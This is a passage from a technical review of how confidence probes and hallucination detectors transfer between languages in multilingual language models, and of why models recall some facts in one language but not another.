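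The explanation offered in *Shared Doubt* is that ranking suffers when the hidden states of a new language look different to the probe, while calibration suffers when the model's accuracy is different. To see how accuracy could matter on its own, suppose right answers receive the same spread of scores in two languages, and so do wrong answers. The AUROC is then the same in both. But if the model is right less often in the second language, more of the answers with any given score are wrong. With accuracy $a_s$ in the training language and $a_t$ in the test language, Bayes' rule gives

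$$\text{odds}_t = \text{odds}_s \times \frac{a_t/(1-a_t)}{a_s/(1-a_s)}$$

where the odds are those of an answer with a particular score being right. Llama answered 27% of the MKQA questions correctly in French and 14% in Japanese, so the factor is 0.44. A score that means a 50% chance of being right in French means only about 31% in Japanese. Someone who knows the accuracy in each language can correct for this.

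Across all pairs of languages, calibration transferred better when the model's accuracy was similar in both. But a difference in accuracy can't explain the poor calibration in Spanish, where Llama's accuracy was 24%, close to its 27% in French. The calibration error of 0.54 means that the probe gave Spanish answers an average probability of roughly 78% of being correct, when only 24% were.

A constant offset for the language would produce this kind of failure, and one could be present because Kyriakou and colleagues rescaled every language's hidden states with the averages of the training language. Any difference between the average French and Spanish hidden states therefore stayed in the data. Mean shifting, which Xiao and colleagues used on their probes, would remove it. But on the exam questions, Llama's French probe had a calibration error of only 0.12 in Spanish, so the offset, if that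 is the cause, isn't a fixed property of the two languages.

### Comparison with other confidence methods

Other methods need no probe. Sequence likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, which avoids penalising long answers. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. Verbalised confidence is the number from 0 to 100 the model gives when asked how confident it is. This table gives the average AUROC across the five languages other than French.

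| Method | Qwen3, MKQA | Qwen3, exam questions | Llama, MKQA | Llama, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French probe | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| French difference of means | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Sequence likelihood needs no training and ranks answers better than the probe in three of the four columns, but the probe is better calibrated. For Qwen3 on MKQA, the probe's calibration error in the five languages is between 0.16 and 0.24, against 0.54 to 0.62 for sequence likelihood. This makes the probe useful to anyone without labelled data in the target language. With some labelled data, rescaling could fix the calibration of sequence likelihood without changing its ranking.

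The paper's description of P(True) as well calibrated is misleading. In Qwen3, P(True)'s calibration error in each language almost equals the share of right answers. We would expect this from a method that gives nearly every answer a probability close to zero.

The strong performance of sequence likelihood also affects how to interpret the probe. By the end of an answer, the hidden states may partly reflect the probability the model assigned to its own words, and the French probe could well be detecting this. Combining the two scores in one predictor would show whether the probe adds information beyond sequence likelihood.

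### Human difficulty in 21 languages

The French probe could also be detecting hard questions. An obscure question is hard in any language, so a difficulty signal would predict errors in every language. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a signal transfers between languages in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*.

The researchers used 3,975 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, contests for school students. Each problem has a difficulty score between 0 and 1, estimated from how many students solved it. GPT-5.1 translated the problems from English into 20 other languages. For every language and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt to predict the difficulty score. They tested each probe on about 1,000 new problems, the same ones in every language. They scored the predictions with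 Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual scores put the problems in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 28 | 16 | 36 |
| Correlation, same language | 0.822 | 0.805 | 0.797 | 0.849 |
| Correlation, other languages | 0.783 | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.783 |
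| Average best layer, same language | 30.1 | 22.6 | 12.1 | 14.3 |
| Average best layer, other languages | 15.7 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| Transfer lost at the best same-language layer | 0.177 | 0.192 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
| Same-language correlation lost at the best transfer layer | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.015 |

The correlations are for the best layer in each case. At that layer, a probe trained in one language is nearly as good in another.

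Researchers usually choose the layer where the probe does best on new examples in the training language. In Llama 3.1 8B, that layer is near 30, where the correlation is about 0.82 in the training language and 0.61 in other languages. Around layer 16, the correlations are about 0.81 and 0.78. Choosing the later layer therefore raises the same-language correlation by 0.014, barely more than the sampling error of a single correlation (about 0.01 with 1,000 problems), but lowers the correlation in other languages by 0.177. A researcher who looked only at the later layer might well conclude that difficulty is mostly specific to each language.

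Civelli and colleagues conclude that models first form an estimate of difficulty that is independent of language and later turn it into a language-specific one. The evidence for the early shared signal is good, at least for these problems, but the later change is less certain. The shared direction might still be present at layer 30, with a probe trained on a single language also using features of that language to become slightly more accurate. Training a probe at layer 30 on 20 languages and testing it on the remaining one would help distinguish the two explanations. Qwen3 also doesn't fit a simple split between shallow and deep layers, because even its same-language probes peak around layer 14 of 36.

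High accuracy on the training task can hide failures in early layers too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes in English on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes classified new statements of that kind almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they consistently labelled true statements as false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. In both studies, only a test on different data showed which layers were suitable.

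### Calibration in the late-intermediate layers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, also looked for the best layers but got a different result. They studied multiple-choice answers in eight model families and more than 100 languages. They used the logit lens, rather than a probe, to read off the probability that each layer gave to the model's final answer.

At the final layer, Llama 3 had a calibration error of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in 14 other languages. That average includes Chinese, where the model's accuracy of 23% was slightly below guessing, so the answer format may have caused trouble in some languages. In a later comparison of seven languages on multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) also found better calibration in English, whether confidence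 was measured by token probabilities, repeated sampling or the model's stated confidence.

In English, calibration generally improved all the way to the final layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3. Kyriakou and colleagues call these middle layers and say they agree with their own results, but layer 24 is well past layer 16, where difficulty probes transferred best. The findings may still be compatible, because a probe can find information before the model has put it in a form that the output step can turn into an answer, which the logit lens can't do.

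An intermediate layer can also have a low calibration error when its probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probability of the eventual answer tends to start near zero in the early layers. If it ends up much too high, its average must pass the model's actual accuracy in between, and the calibration error will usually be low around that point. On maths word problems in Bengali, Llama 3 was right 18% of the time, and one confidence measure had a calibration error of 66% at the final layer and 1.6% at layer 23. That improvement alone doesn't show that layer 23 has any information about which answers are right.

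AUROC is a better guide to whether the intermediate layers contain extra information. In Llama 3 they do: moving from the final layer to the best intermediate one raised the average AUROC from 0.64 to 0.71, and averaging several good layers raised it to 0.74. In Aya, a model family built for many languages, the AUROC was 0.68 at the final layer, 0.67 at the best intermediate one and 0.69 with averaging, so most of the benefit was a better overall level of confidence.

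Zhou and colleagues get their best calibration by choosing a separate set of layers for each language, which cuts Llama 3's average error from 22.4% to 6.0%. Closely related languages often have similar sets. But the method needs labelled examples in every language, so it doesn't test whether a signal found in one language works in another.

### Human difficulty and the model's own errors

Civelli and colleagues say their probes estimate how difficult a problem is "according to the model itself", but the labels come from students and are the same in every language. The problems that students find hard may not be the ones a model gets wrong.

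Even in English, probes can predict human difficulty much better than they predict a model's own success. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes for both on the same competition problems. Across two Qwen2.5-Math models and three reasoning settings of GPT-OSS-20B, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. The lowest figure was for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting. A signal for human difficulty that transfers across languages may therefore be a fairly poor predictor of when a capable model will fail.

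Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried to predict the labels from the words of the problem alone. This reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, so a large part of the difficulty signal could come from a problem's topic and wording. Translation preserves the topic and presumably leaves most numbers and formulas unchanged, so 21 translations of a maths problem are a rather easy test of transfer. Repeating the experiment with the model's own success rate in each language as the label would be more informative.

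The French probe in *Shared Doubt* predicts the model's own errors in other languages, with moderate accuracy and uneven results. The probes in the difficulty study transfer more consistently, but they predict how students did rather than the model's errors. Neither study shows that a model uses the signal.

Civelli and colleagues acknowledge this and point to English steering results in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025). Pushing the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy" made its answers shorter and more accurate, and Lugoloobi and Russell report that it reduced hallucination. In their main example, however, the unsteered model keeps repeating the fragment "legitim" rather than inventing anything, while the steered model writes some code and reaches the right answer. Keeping a small maths model out of a loop is useful, but it is quite different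 from changing whether the model recognises that it can't solve a problem. Civelli and colleagues leave open whether a difficulty direction from one language would steer a model in another.

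## Hallucination detectors moved from one language to another

Kyriakou and colleagues found that a confidence probe trained in French worked moderately well in five other languages. Three other studies from 2026 transferred hallucination detectors between languages, with results ranging from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. In each, the detector is a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is a hallucination. The studies differ in whose answers they judge, how they label them and what the detector takes as input. These differences probably explain much of the variation in their results.

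### English-trained detectors in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu

The most pessimistic results come from Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* They tested Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. Three tasks asked for a place's capital, country or official language. The other two used multiple-choice exam questions in science and the humanities, which weren't available in Urdu.

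Each model answered in every language, and a factual answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer. Llama 70B, for example, correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German, but gave a different wrong answer in each of Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

The internal detector is a small neural network that takes as input the activity in the model's final layer at the first token of the answer. One version uses the output of the attention heads and the other that of the MLP. The researchers compared both with semantic entropy and with SelfCheckGPT, which measures how closely the wording of an answer matches that of 20 other sampled answers. Neither sampling method needs labelled data.

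The table gives averages over the four models, using the attention version of the internal detector. All columns except accuracy are AUROCs.

| Task and language | Model's accuracy | Detector trained in the same language | Detector trained in English | Detector trained in all languages | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, German | 64% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Capitals, Hindi | 32% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
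| Capitals, Bengali | 28% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Capitals, Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Science exams, German | 54% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Science exams, Hindi | 42% | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Science exams, Bengali | 42% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

On the capitals questions, average accuracy falls from 77% in English to 26% in Urdu, while the AUROC of detectors trained in the tested language falls only from 0.80 to 0.70. Datta and colleagues therefore call the detectors relatively robust. This slightly overstates their robustness, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, so the detectors have lost a third of their advantage over guessing.

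Detectors trained only in English do badly on the capitals questions in other languages. Their advantage over guessing is half that of a German-trained detector in German, and a tenth that of an Urdu-trained detector in Urdu. Transfer is much better on the exam questions, although the paper concludes that it is poor in general. On the science questions, the English detectors keep more than four fifths of the same-language detectors' advantage in German and Bengali, and about three fifths in Hindi. The humanities results are similar.

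One likely reason is the format of the answers. An exam answer starts with the letter A, B, C or D in every language, while the answer to a question about a capital starts with a piece of a word, often in another script. The final layer mostly prepares the next token, so its activity should look more alike across languages on the exam questions. Averaging over the first ten tokens helped somewhat. Datta and colleagues didn't try the detector on earlier layers, because previous work had found no benefit from doing so. The study of human difficulty in 21 languages suggests that this choice was risky, because the best layer for a probe in its own language can be a poor one for transfer.

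With labelled data in the target language, the internal detectors beat both sampling methods, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, on average in every task and language. Detectors trained on English do worse than both methods on the factual questions but better on the exam questions. On capitals, semantic entropy beats the English-trained detector in all four languages. SelfCheckGPT beats it by more, but its scores look fragile. For Mistral 24B on the German country questions, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was 0.87 with 20 samples but averaged 0.62 over runs with 10, 15 and 20 samples.

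### Two explanations for poor transfer

Training the detector on all five languages together almost restores same-language performance. This helps anyone who can collect some labels in each language, but the detector may have learned a separate rule for each language.

Datta and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a single measurement averages −5 for hallucinations and 5 for correct answers in English, but 10 for hallucinations and −10 for correct answers in Urdu. The two groups are easy to separate in either language, but a rule learned from English gets almost everything wrong in Urdu. If real detectors behaved this way, their AUROC in Urdu would be near 0. The actual scores are mostly a little above 0.50, which is consistent with the directions that separate the two groups in each language being closer to perpendicular than opposite.

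*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the signals are oriented differently in different languages. It had eight models judge 1,500 true and false claims in eight languages. In Arabic, the verdicts of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.52, although a probe on the same hidden states reached 0.87. Shifting and rotating the Arabic hidden states to line up with the English ones raised the verdicts' AUROC to 0.84 without changing the model's weights. A rotation preserves all distances, so it can't improve the result by discarding irrelevant information. Across the eight models, the correction closed 75% of the gap between English and the other languages. However, each claim has the same label in every language, so the result concerns truth rather than what the model can recall.

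A shared direction could also transfer badly if it tracks the wrong thing. Suppose a signal perfectly reflects English knowledge only, as in the earlier Greek example. Let $a_e$ be the model's accuracy in English and $a_t$ its accuracy in the target language. If every question it gets right in the target language is also one it gets right in English, the signal's AUROC in the target language is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1-a_e}{1-a_t}\right)$$

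Llama 70B answered 86% of the capitals questions correctly in English and 31% in Urdu, for which the formula gives 0.60. Its English-trained detector scored 0.55 in Urdu. On the science questions in German, the formula gives 0.92 and the detector scored 0.79. Across these two tasks and all the languages tested, Llama 70B's transfer scores rise and fall roughly with the formula's values. Part of the apparent failure to transfer could therefore arise because the detector has learned to recognize whether a place is familiar to the model, in any language, but is scored on whether the model can name the capital in Urdu.

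We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right. A graded signal, such as how famous a place is, could do better than the formula allows, because the capitals that Llama knows in Urdu are probably the famous ones. The accuracies imply that Llama 70B answered at least 55% of the questions correctly in English and incorrectly in Urdu. A tracking test would have to score these questions separately, but the published scores combine them with the rest.

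### CrossHallu: measuring how processing changes

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six models in English and Arabic on 772 matched questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o labelled each answer as hallucinated or not, with "I don't know" counted as not hallucinated. Its labels agreed with a bilingual annotator's on 91% of 180 sampled answers.

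Their detector doesn't read hidden states directly. It uses three groups of summary measurements, taken while the model writes its answer:

- Changes between layers. For every second layer, the researchers calculate the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and its hidden state two layers later, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They also turn each hidden state into a probability distribution and calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two, roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
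- Changes in attention. They apply the same two measures to the attention patterns of successive selected layers.
- Token probabilities. They record the highest and lowest probability the model gives to any token at each step, then summarise these over the answer. One summary counts the steps at which no token had a probability of at least 0.1.

Arabic words tend to break into more varied tokens with lower probabilities, so the raw measurements are on different scales in the two languages. For the transfer tests, Alansari and colleagues therefore rescaled each measurement $x$ separately in each language:

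$$x' = \Phi^{-1}\big(F(x)\big)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of answers in that language with a lower value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into a position on a standard bell curve. An Arabic answer that exceeds 84% of the other Arabic answers on some measurement gets a value of about 1, and so does an English answer that exceeds 84% of the English ones. The method needs no Arabic labels, but it needs a batch of Arabic answers, which in this study was the test set.

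The table shows the AUROC in each test language, before and after switching the training language.

| Model | English, trained in English | English, trained in Arabic | Arabic, trained in Arabic | Arabic, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
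| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Only Phi-4-mini's detector transfers in both directions without a noticeable loss. Aya's does nearly as well from English to Arabic but loses most of its advantage over guessing in the other direction. ALLaM and SILMA, the two Arabic-focused models, do worst in Arabic when the detector was trained on English. With 193 test questions, each score has a standard error of around 0.04, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The paper's error bars are narrower because they only cover the randomness in training the detector.

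Changing the language generally lowered the detectors' scores more than changing the questions. A detector trained on HalluScore, a separate set of questions written for Arabic, averaged 0.68 on the Arabic TruthfulQA questions. One trained on the English versions of those questions averaged 0.63.

SILMA's scores below 0.50 come from one group of measurements, the changes between hidden states. The English detector scored 0.32 in Arabic when it used only these, so it tended to rank the answers in reverse. It scored 0.75 with only attention and token probabilities, close to the 0.79 of an Arabic detector using the same measurements. SILMA could therefore have been one of the better models for transfer if the detector had used different measurements.

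The paper concludes that hidden states are the most transferable group of measurements, but its cross-lingual results don't support this. Averaged over the six models and both directions, changes between hidden states alone score 0.56, token probabilities 0.58 and attention 0.61. Changes between hidden states are the strongest group when training and testing use the same language.

Even Phi-4-mini's result isn't evidence for a shared direction. If the hidden state moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1) in English and from (0, 1) to (−1, 1) in Arabic, the cosine similarity between the start and end points is 0.71 in both languages, although the Arabic points are the English ones rotated by 90 degrees. A detector based on cosine similarity would transfer perfectly in that case, but a direction taken from the English hidden states would not. Good transfer in this study means that hallucinating changes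 the model's processing by similar amounts and at similar depths in both languages. This could be enough for a warning system, but it doesn't provide a vector for steering the model.

### MultiHaluDet: translated answers with copied labels

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports the highest scores. Its detector combines token probabilities with statistics on hidden states from up to 32 layers, such as their length and spread, and passes them through several classifiers. With Mistral 7B, the detector's AUROC on HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers, is 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bengali and 0.79 in Amharic. The corresponding scores on questions from TriviaQA are 0.98, 0.96, 0.88 and 0.76.

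The answers came from the benchmark, not from Mistral. Each question is paired with a right or wrong answer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash translated both while keeping the original label. For a question about which film used the song "Do You Know Where You're Going To?", the right answer is *Mahogany* and the wrong one is *Love Story* in all four languages. The label doesn't depend on whether Mistral could have named the film in Amharic, so the study doesn't test which questions Mistral can answer in each language.

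Writing style may also give the detector an easier way to tell right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the right answers come from the dataset, while Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, wrote the wrong ones. Any difference in style between the two sources would help the detector, and translation could preserve some of that difference.

These results may not show transfer at all. Singh describes the study as testing generalisation from English, but Alvi and colleagues don't specify whether they trained the detector on English alone or also on the translated data. Their phrase "without requiring language-specific fine-tuning" doesn't resolve this, because it refers to the language model, whose weights stay fixed in either case.

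### isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho

For languages with much less training data, the evidence comes from models' answers rather than their internal activity. In *Multi-Hall-SA*, Ralethe and Buys (2026) took facts from South African government web pages and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert matching errors in English and four other languages. In one false statement, the Department of Social Development issues identity documents, which is the job of the Department of Home Affairs. Four models then judged 3,500 statements per language, half of them false.

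The models had lower F1 scores in every other language than in English. F1 combines the share of flagged statements that are false with the share of false statements that the model flags. Gemma 3 12B scored 86% in English and 71–78% in the other languages, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% in English and 51–59% in the others. Flagging every statement would score 67%, so a model could score below that just by flagging too few statements.

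The model's errors suggest this kind of reluctance. For 21.7% of the false statements, it flagged the English version but missed the one in the other language. It accepted the English version and wrongly flagged the other one for only 4.7% of the true statements. A constant offset for each language could produce this imbalance, but the paper gives only scores based on yes-or-no verdicts, which can't distinguish a shifted threshold from a weaker signal.

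Supplying relevant facts with each statement raised F1 by about 11 points in the South African languages and 5 in English, which roughly halved the gap. The paper reports a 59% reduction, but its scores by language give 49%. Missing or inaccessible knowledge therefore seems to explain part of the problem. It may not explain all of it, because in Ahmad and colleagues' study a probe could detect whether Arabic claims were true, although the model's own verdicts on them were no better than chance. A probe on the isiZulu or Sepedi statements would show whether the same is true in those languages.

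### What the comparisons can separate

| Study | Answers judged | Source of labels | What the detector reads | Target language in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | The model's own | Match with a reference answer | Final layer, first answer token | Excluded in one test, included in another |
| Alansari and colleagues | The model's own | GPT-4o | Changes between layers, attention, token probabilities | Unlabelled answers, for rescaling |
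| Alvi and colleagues | Supplied and translated | English original | Statistics from many layers | Not specified |
| Ralethe and Buys | Supplied statements | Inserted errors | The model's stated verdict | No training |

The effect of including the target language in training is the clearest, because Datta and colleagues compare training with and without it on the same models, questions and labels. On capitals, including it raises the average AUROC by 0.10 in German and 0.15 in Urdu, although some of the gain may come from more training data. The English–Arabic study also shows that the model and the choice of measurements matter a lot, since it varies each while keeping the questions fixed.

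The effect of the task is harder to isolate. Detectors transfer better on exam questions than on questions about capitals, but the two tasks also differ in answer format and in how far accuracy falls outside English. The amount of training data in a language doesn't explain the pattern by itself, because on the science exams detectors keep about as much of their same-language advantage in Bengali as in German.

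None of these studies compares transfer with and without separate rescaling for each language, or across several layers. They also don't label the same answers in two ways, although the labelling method can change the result. On the capitals questions, matching against the reference answer agreed with human judgement for 90% of a sample in English but only 80–82% in the other languages, mostly because it marked correct answers wrong when they were spelled differently.

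The Hinglish probes may have a worse version of this problem. Singh counted an answer as right if enough of its words matched the reference. By that measure, Qwen2.5-7B was right 81.5% of the time in English and 3.3% in Hindi, although it only had to find the answer in a passage. A gap that large suggests the matching rejected many correct Hindi answers, perhaps because the model wrote them in English. The English-trained probes also scored higher on Hinglish than English probes did on English, where the best AUROCs were only 0.77 to 0.84. That would be odd for a signal of not knowing, but would make sense if the Hinglish labels partly recorded which language the model answered in.

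## Facts a model knows in one language and not in another

Aggarwal and colleagues asked several models which country Rashed Al Shashai comes from. The models correctly answered Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but got it wrong in English, Hindi and Swahili.

Facts like this are the hardest test of a signal for not knowing. To pass the tracking test here, the signal must be low when the question is in Arabic and high when it is in any of the other three languages. A signal that reflects only fame or general difficulty can't do this, because Al Shashai is equally famous whatever the language of the question.

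### What an average score can hide

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers the same 1,000 questions in English and in Swahili:

| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 300 | 250 |
| Wrong in English | 30 | 420 |

Suppose a signal perfectly tracks what the model knows in English and keeps the same value when the question is in Swahili. It correctly predicts the result for 72% of the 1,000 Swahili questions, made up of 300 that the model gets right in both languages and 420 that it gets wrong in both. It is wrong on all 280 questions that the model gets right in only one language. Predicting that every Swahili answer is wrong would score 67%.

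The signal's AUROC in Swahili is 0.77, about the same as that of Kyriakou and colleagues' French probe in other languages. But if a developer let the model answer in Swahili whenever the signal was low, it would answer 550 questions and get 250 of them wrong.

### How often the languages disagree

The clearest numbers come from Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), who tested five models in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* on ECLeKTic, the benchmark of facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. They report each model's accuracy in the language of the article, its accuracy in the other languages, and how often it was right in both. The remaining columns of this table are calculated from those figures by subtraction, in rounded percentages.

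| Model | Right in both | Only in the article's language | Only in the other language | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | 20 | 9 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 | 16 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29 | 11 | 7 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 14 | 8 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 21 | 7 | 49 |

The two languages disagree in 18–29% of cases. ECLeKTic deliberately collects facts of this kind, so the share is probably lower for everyday questions. Some disagreements are also due to chance, because each figure depends on a single sampled answer per question, and an unsure model may be right once and wrong the next time even in the same language.

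Aggarwal and colleagues tested 14 open models on about 800 questions in 13 languages, matching each language with a country. Llama 3 70B had an error rate of 2.4% when the question was in the language of the country it was about, and 9.9% in other languages. For Llama 3 8B, the error rates were 4.6% and 25.8%. The gap remained even in languages with more training data. Averaged over all the models, the error rates were 4% and 30% for the four languages with the most data, and 30% and 54% for the five with the least.

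This comparison is flawed, though, because the right answer to an Arabic question about Saudi Arabia is always "Saudi Arabia". A model that gives this answer whenever it sees an unfamiliar name in an Arabic question will get every such question right without knowing anything about the people or places in them. The correct answers about Al Shashai in Arabic and Dharan in Nepali could be guesses of this kind. One could check this by counting how often a model wrongly answers "Saudi Arabia" to Arabic questions about other countries.

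The gap can also favour either language. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and pairs each with an English translation. It sorts the results into the same four groups as the invented example. Some questions cover topics documented mostly in local sources, such as folk practices or regional dishes. On these, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 75% of the time in the original language and 63% in English, so it got at least 12% of them right only in the original. Llama 3.1 8B did better in English, with 35% against 30% in the original.

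Only part of Gemini's gap comes from local knowledge. It was 5.6 points better in the original language on questions about subjects such as mathematics and physics, perhaps because the translations introduced errors. The questions are also multiple-choice, and with four options, a model that guesses at random in both languages will be right in exactly one of them 37.5% of the time. Llama's 30% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the facts it seems to know in one language are probably lucky guesses. A tracking test would need open questions and several sampled answers to each.

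### Separate storage in small trained models

One explanation for the gap is that a model stores the same fact separately for each language, or stores it for one language only. This is hard to test on a commercial model because nobody outside the company knows which facts its training data contained in which language. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, avoided this problem by training very small models, typically with about 2 million parameters, on synthetic data they created.

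The training data describe, in two artificial languages, when and where imaginary people were born and died. Each language is a set of sentence templates, and the two share no words except names, cities and years. Some events appear in both languages and the rest in only one. The researchers then asked about the events that appear in only one language, using the other language.

Most models that had seen a fact in several wordings were nearly perfect when the question was in the language of the training data. Accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%, and accuracy in the original language did not predict these failures. Accuracy in the other language rose with the share of events that appeared in both languages, which the researchers varied from 0 to 30%.

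Models that never saw any event in both languages got 99% of birth years right when tested in the other language, but only 55% of death years and about 9% of cities. Blum and colleagues explain the differences by how useful the language is as a clue to the answer and how easy the language is to detect. Real Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than English texts do, and the artificial data had similar imbalances. Early in training, before a model has learned where each person was born, it can improve its guesses by using the language. The language then becomes a large part of the hidden state, and the model learns later facts in a form tied to that language.

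They tested both parts of this explanation. They varied how useful the clue was by adding new events, each in only one language, that made the imbalance between the languages smaller or larger. Recall in the other language was worst with the larger imbalance. They then made the language harder to detect by having the models read single characters instead of whole words, which makes two languages look more alike, and recall improved. Recall fell when they put one of the languages in capitals, which makes it easy to recognise again.

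The same shortcut could lead a model to guess "Saudi Arabia" in Arabic. The correct Arabic answer and the wrong Swahili one would then have the same cause, and the model might not have stored the fact in any language.

Blum and colleagues also measured how similarly a model represents a fact in two languages:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X, Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X, X)}\right]$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the hidden states for sentences in the two languages, and sim is their average cosine similarity. A score near 1 means that the languages differ no more from each other than sentences within one language do. Across the small models, this score correlated at 0.97 with recall in the other language. For individual facts in Gemma 2 2B, tested on ECLeKTic, it predicted correct answers in the other language with an AUROC of only about 0.65. Separate representations therefore seem to explain some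 of the variation between facts in a real model, but most of it remains unexplained.

Storing facts separately by language would help a signal for not knowing, because the hidden states for the Arabic and Swahili questions would differ. But a model that separates its languages that much might also have a different direction for not knowing in each one.

### Answers lost on the way to the output language

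Another explanation is that the model finds the answer in an internal space shared across languages but fails to express it in the language of the question. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, looked for evidence of this in Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M, using 2,619 facts in up to 12 languages. They used the logit lens to track how highly each layer ranked the right answer in the target language, its English equivalent and the wrong answer the model eventually gave.

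When someone asks Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the English word "Ottawa" appears in the middle layers, but the model writes the Chinese for "Toronto". Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in other examples. The right answer starts to rise in the ranking around layer 12 of 32. The model switches to the target language from about layer 28, where the wrong answer overtakes the right one.

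To test whether the last layers cause the errors, they replaced them with a simple linear formula:

$$h^{(N)} \approx W h^{(n)} + b$$

Here $N$ is the final layer and $n$ is an earlier one (layer 30 in Llama 2 and layer 21 in BLOOM). They fitted $W$ and $b$ separately for each language, using 25 facts the model already got right for each type of question. This shortcut raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. The facts used for fitting can't account for the gain, because the models had already answered them correctly.

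This is good evidence that the last layers cause some errors. However, the shortcut removed only about 16% of Llama 2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's, which modestly supports the paper's conclusion that the switch of language is the main point of failure. A better replacement for the last layers might correct more errors, and the models may be unable to recall some of the remaining facts in any language. The logit lens may also overstate the role of English.

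Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, found a similar pattern in three other models. They took the hidden state of the last token from an English prompt and inserted it into a prompt in another language. The results suggest that models build up information about the subject in much the same way in every language, while the step that extracts the answer depends on the language. The study covers only questions that the models answered correctly, so it doesn't show how recall fails.

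The failure can also happen earlier than the last layers. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues studied questions that need two facts. When asked for the capital of the actor Anna Faris's country of citizenship, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. One attention head drew on neurons related to the United States in English, but on neurons related to Canada in Italian. Turning up the United States neurons and turning down the Canada neurons made the model answer "Washington" in Italian too.

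Sun and colleagues' results don't support their general conclusion that the model has the knowledge in every language and only fails to retrieve it. Even in English, the model answered only 23% of the test questions correctly. When they retrained the 40 attention heads they had ranked most important, average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. Retraining 100 heads from the bottom of the ranking raised it to 17.6%, about two thirds of that gain. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on which heads they retrained.

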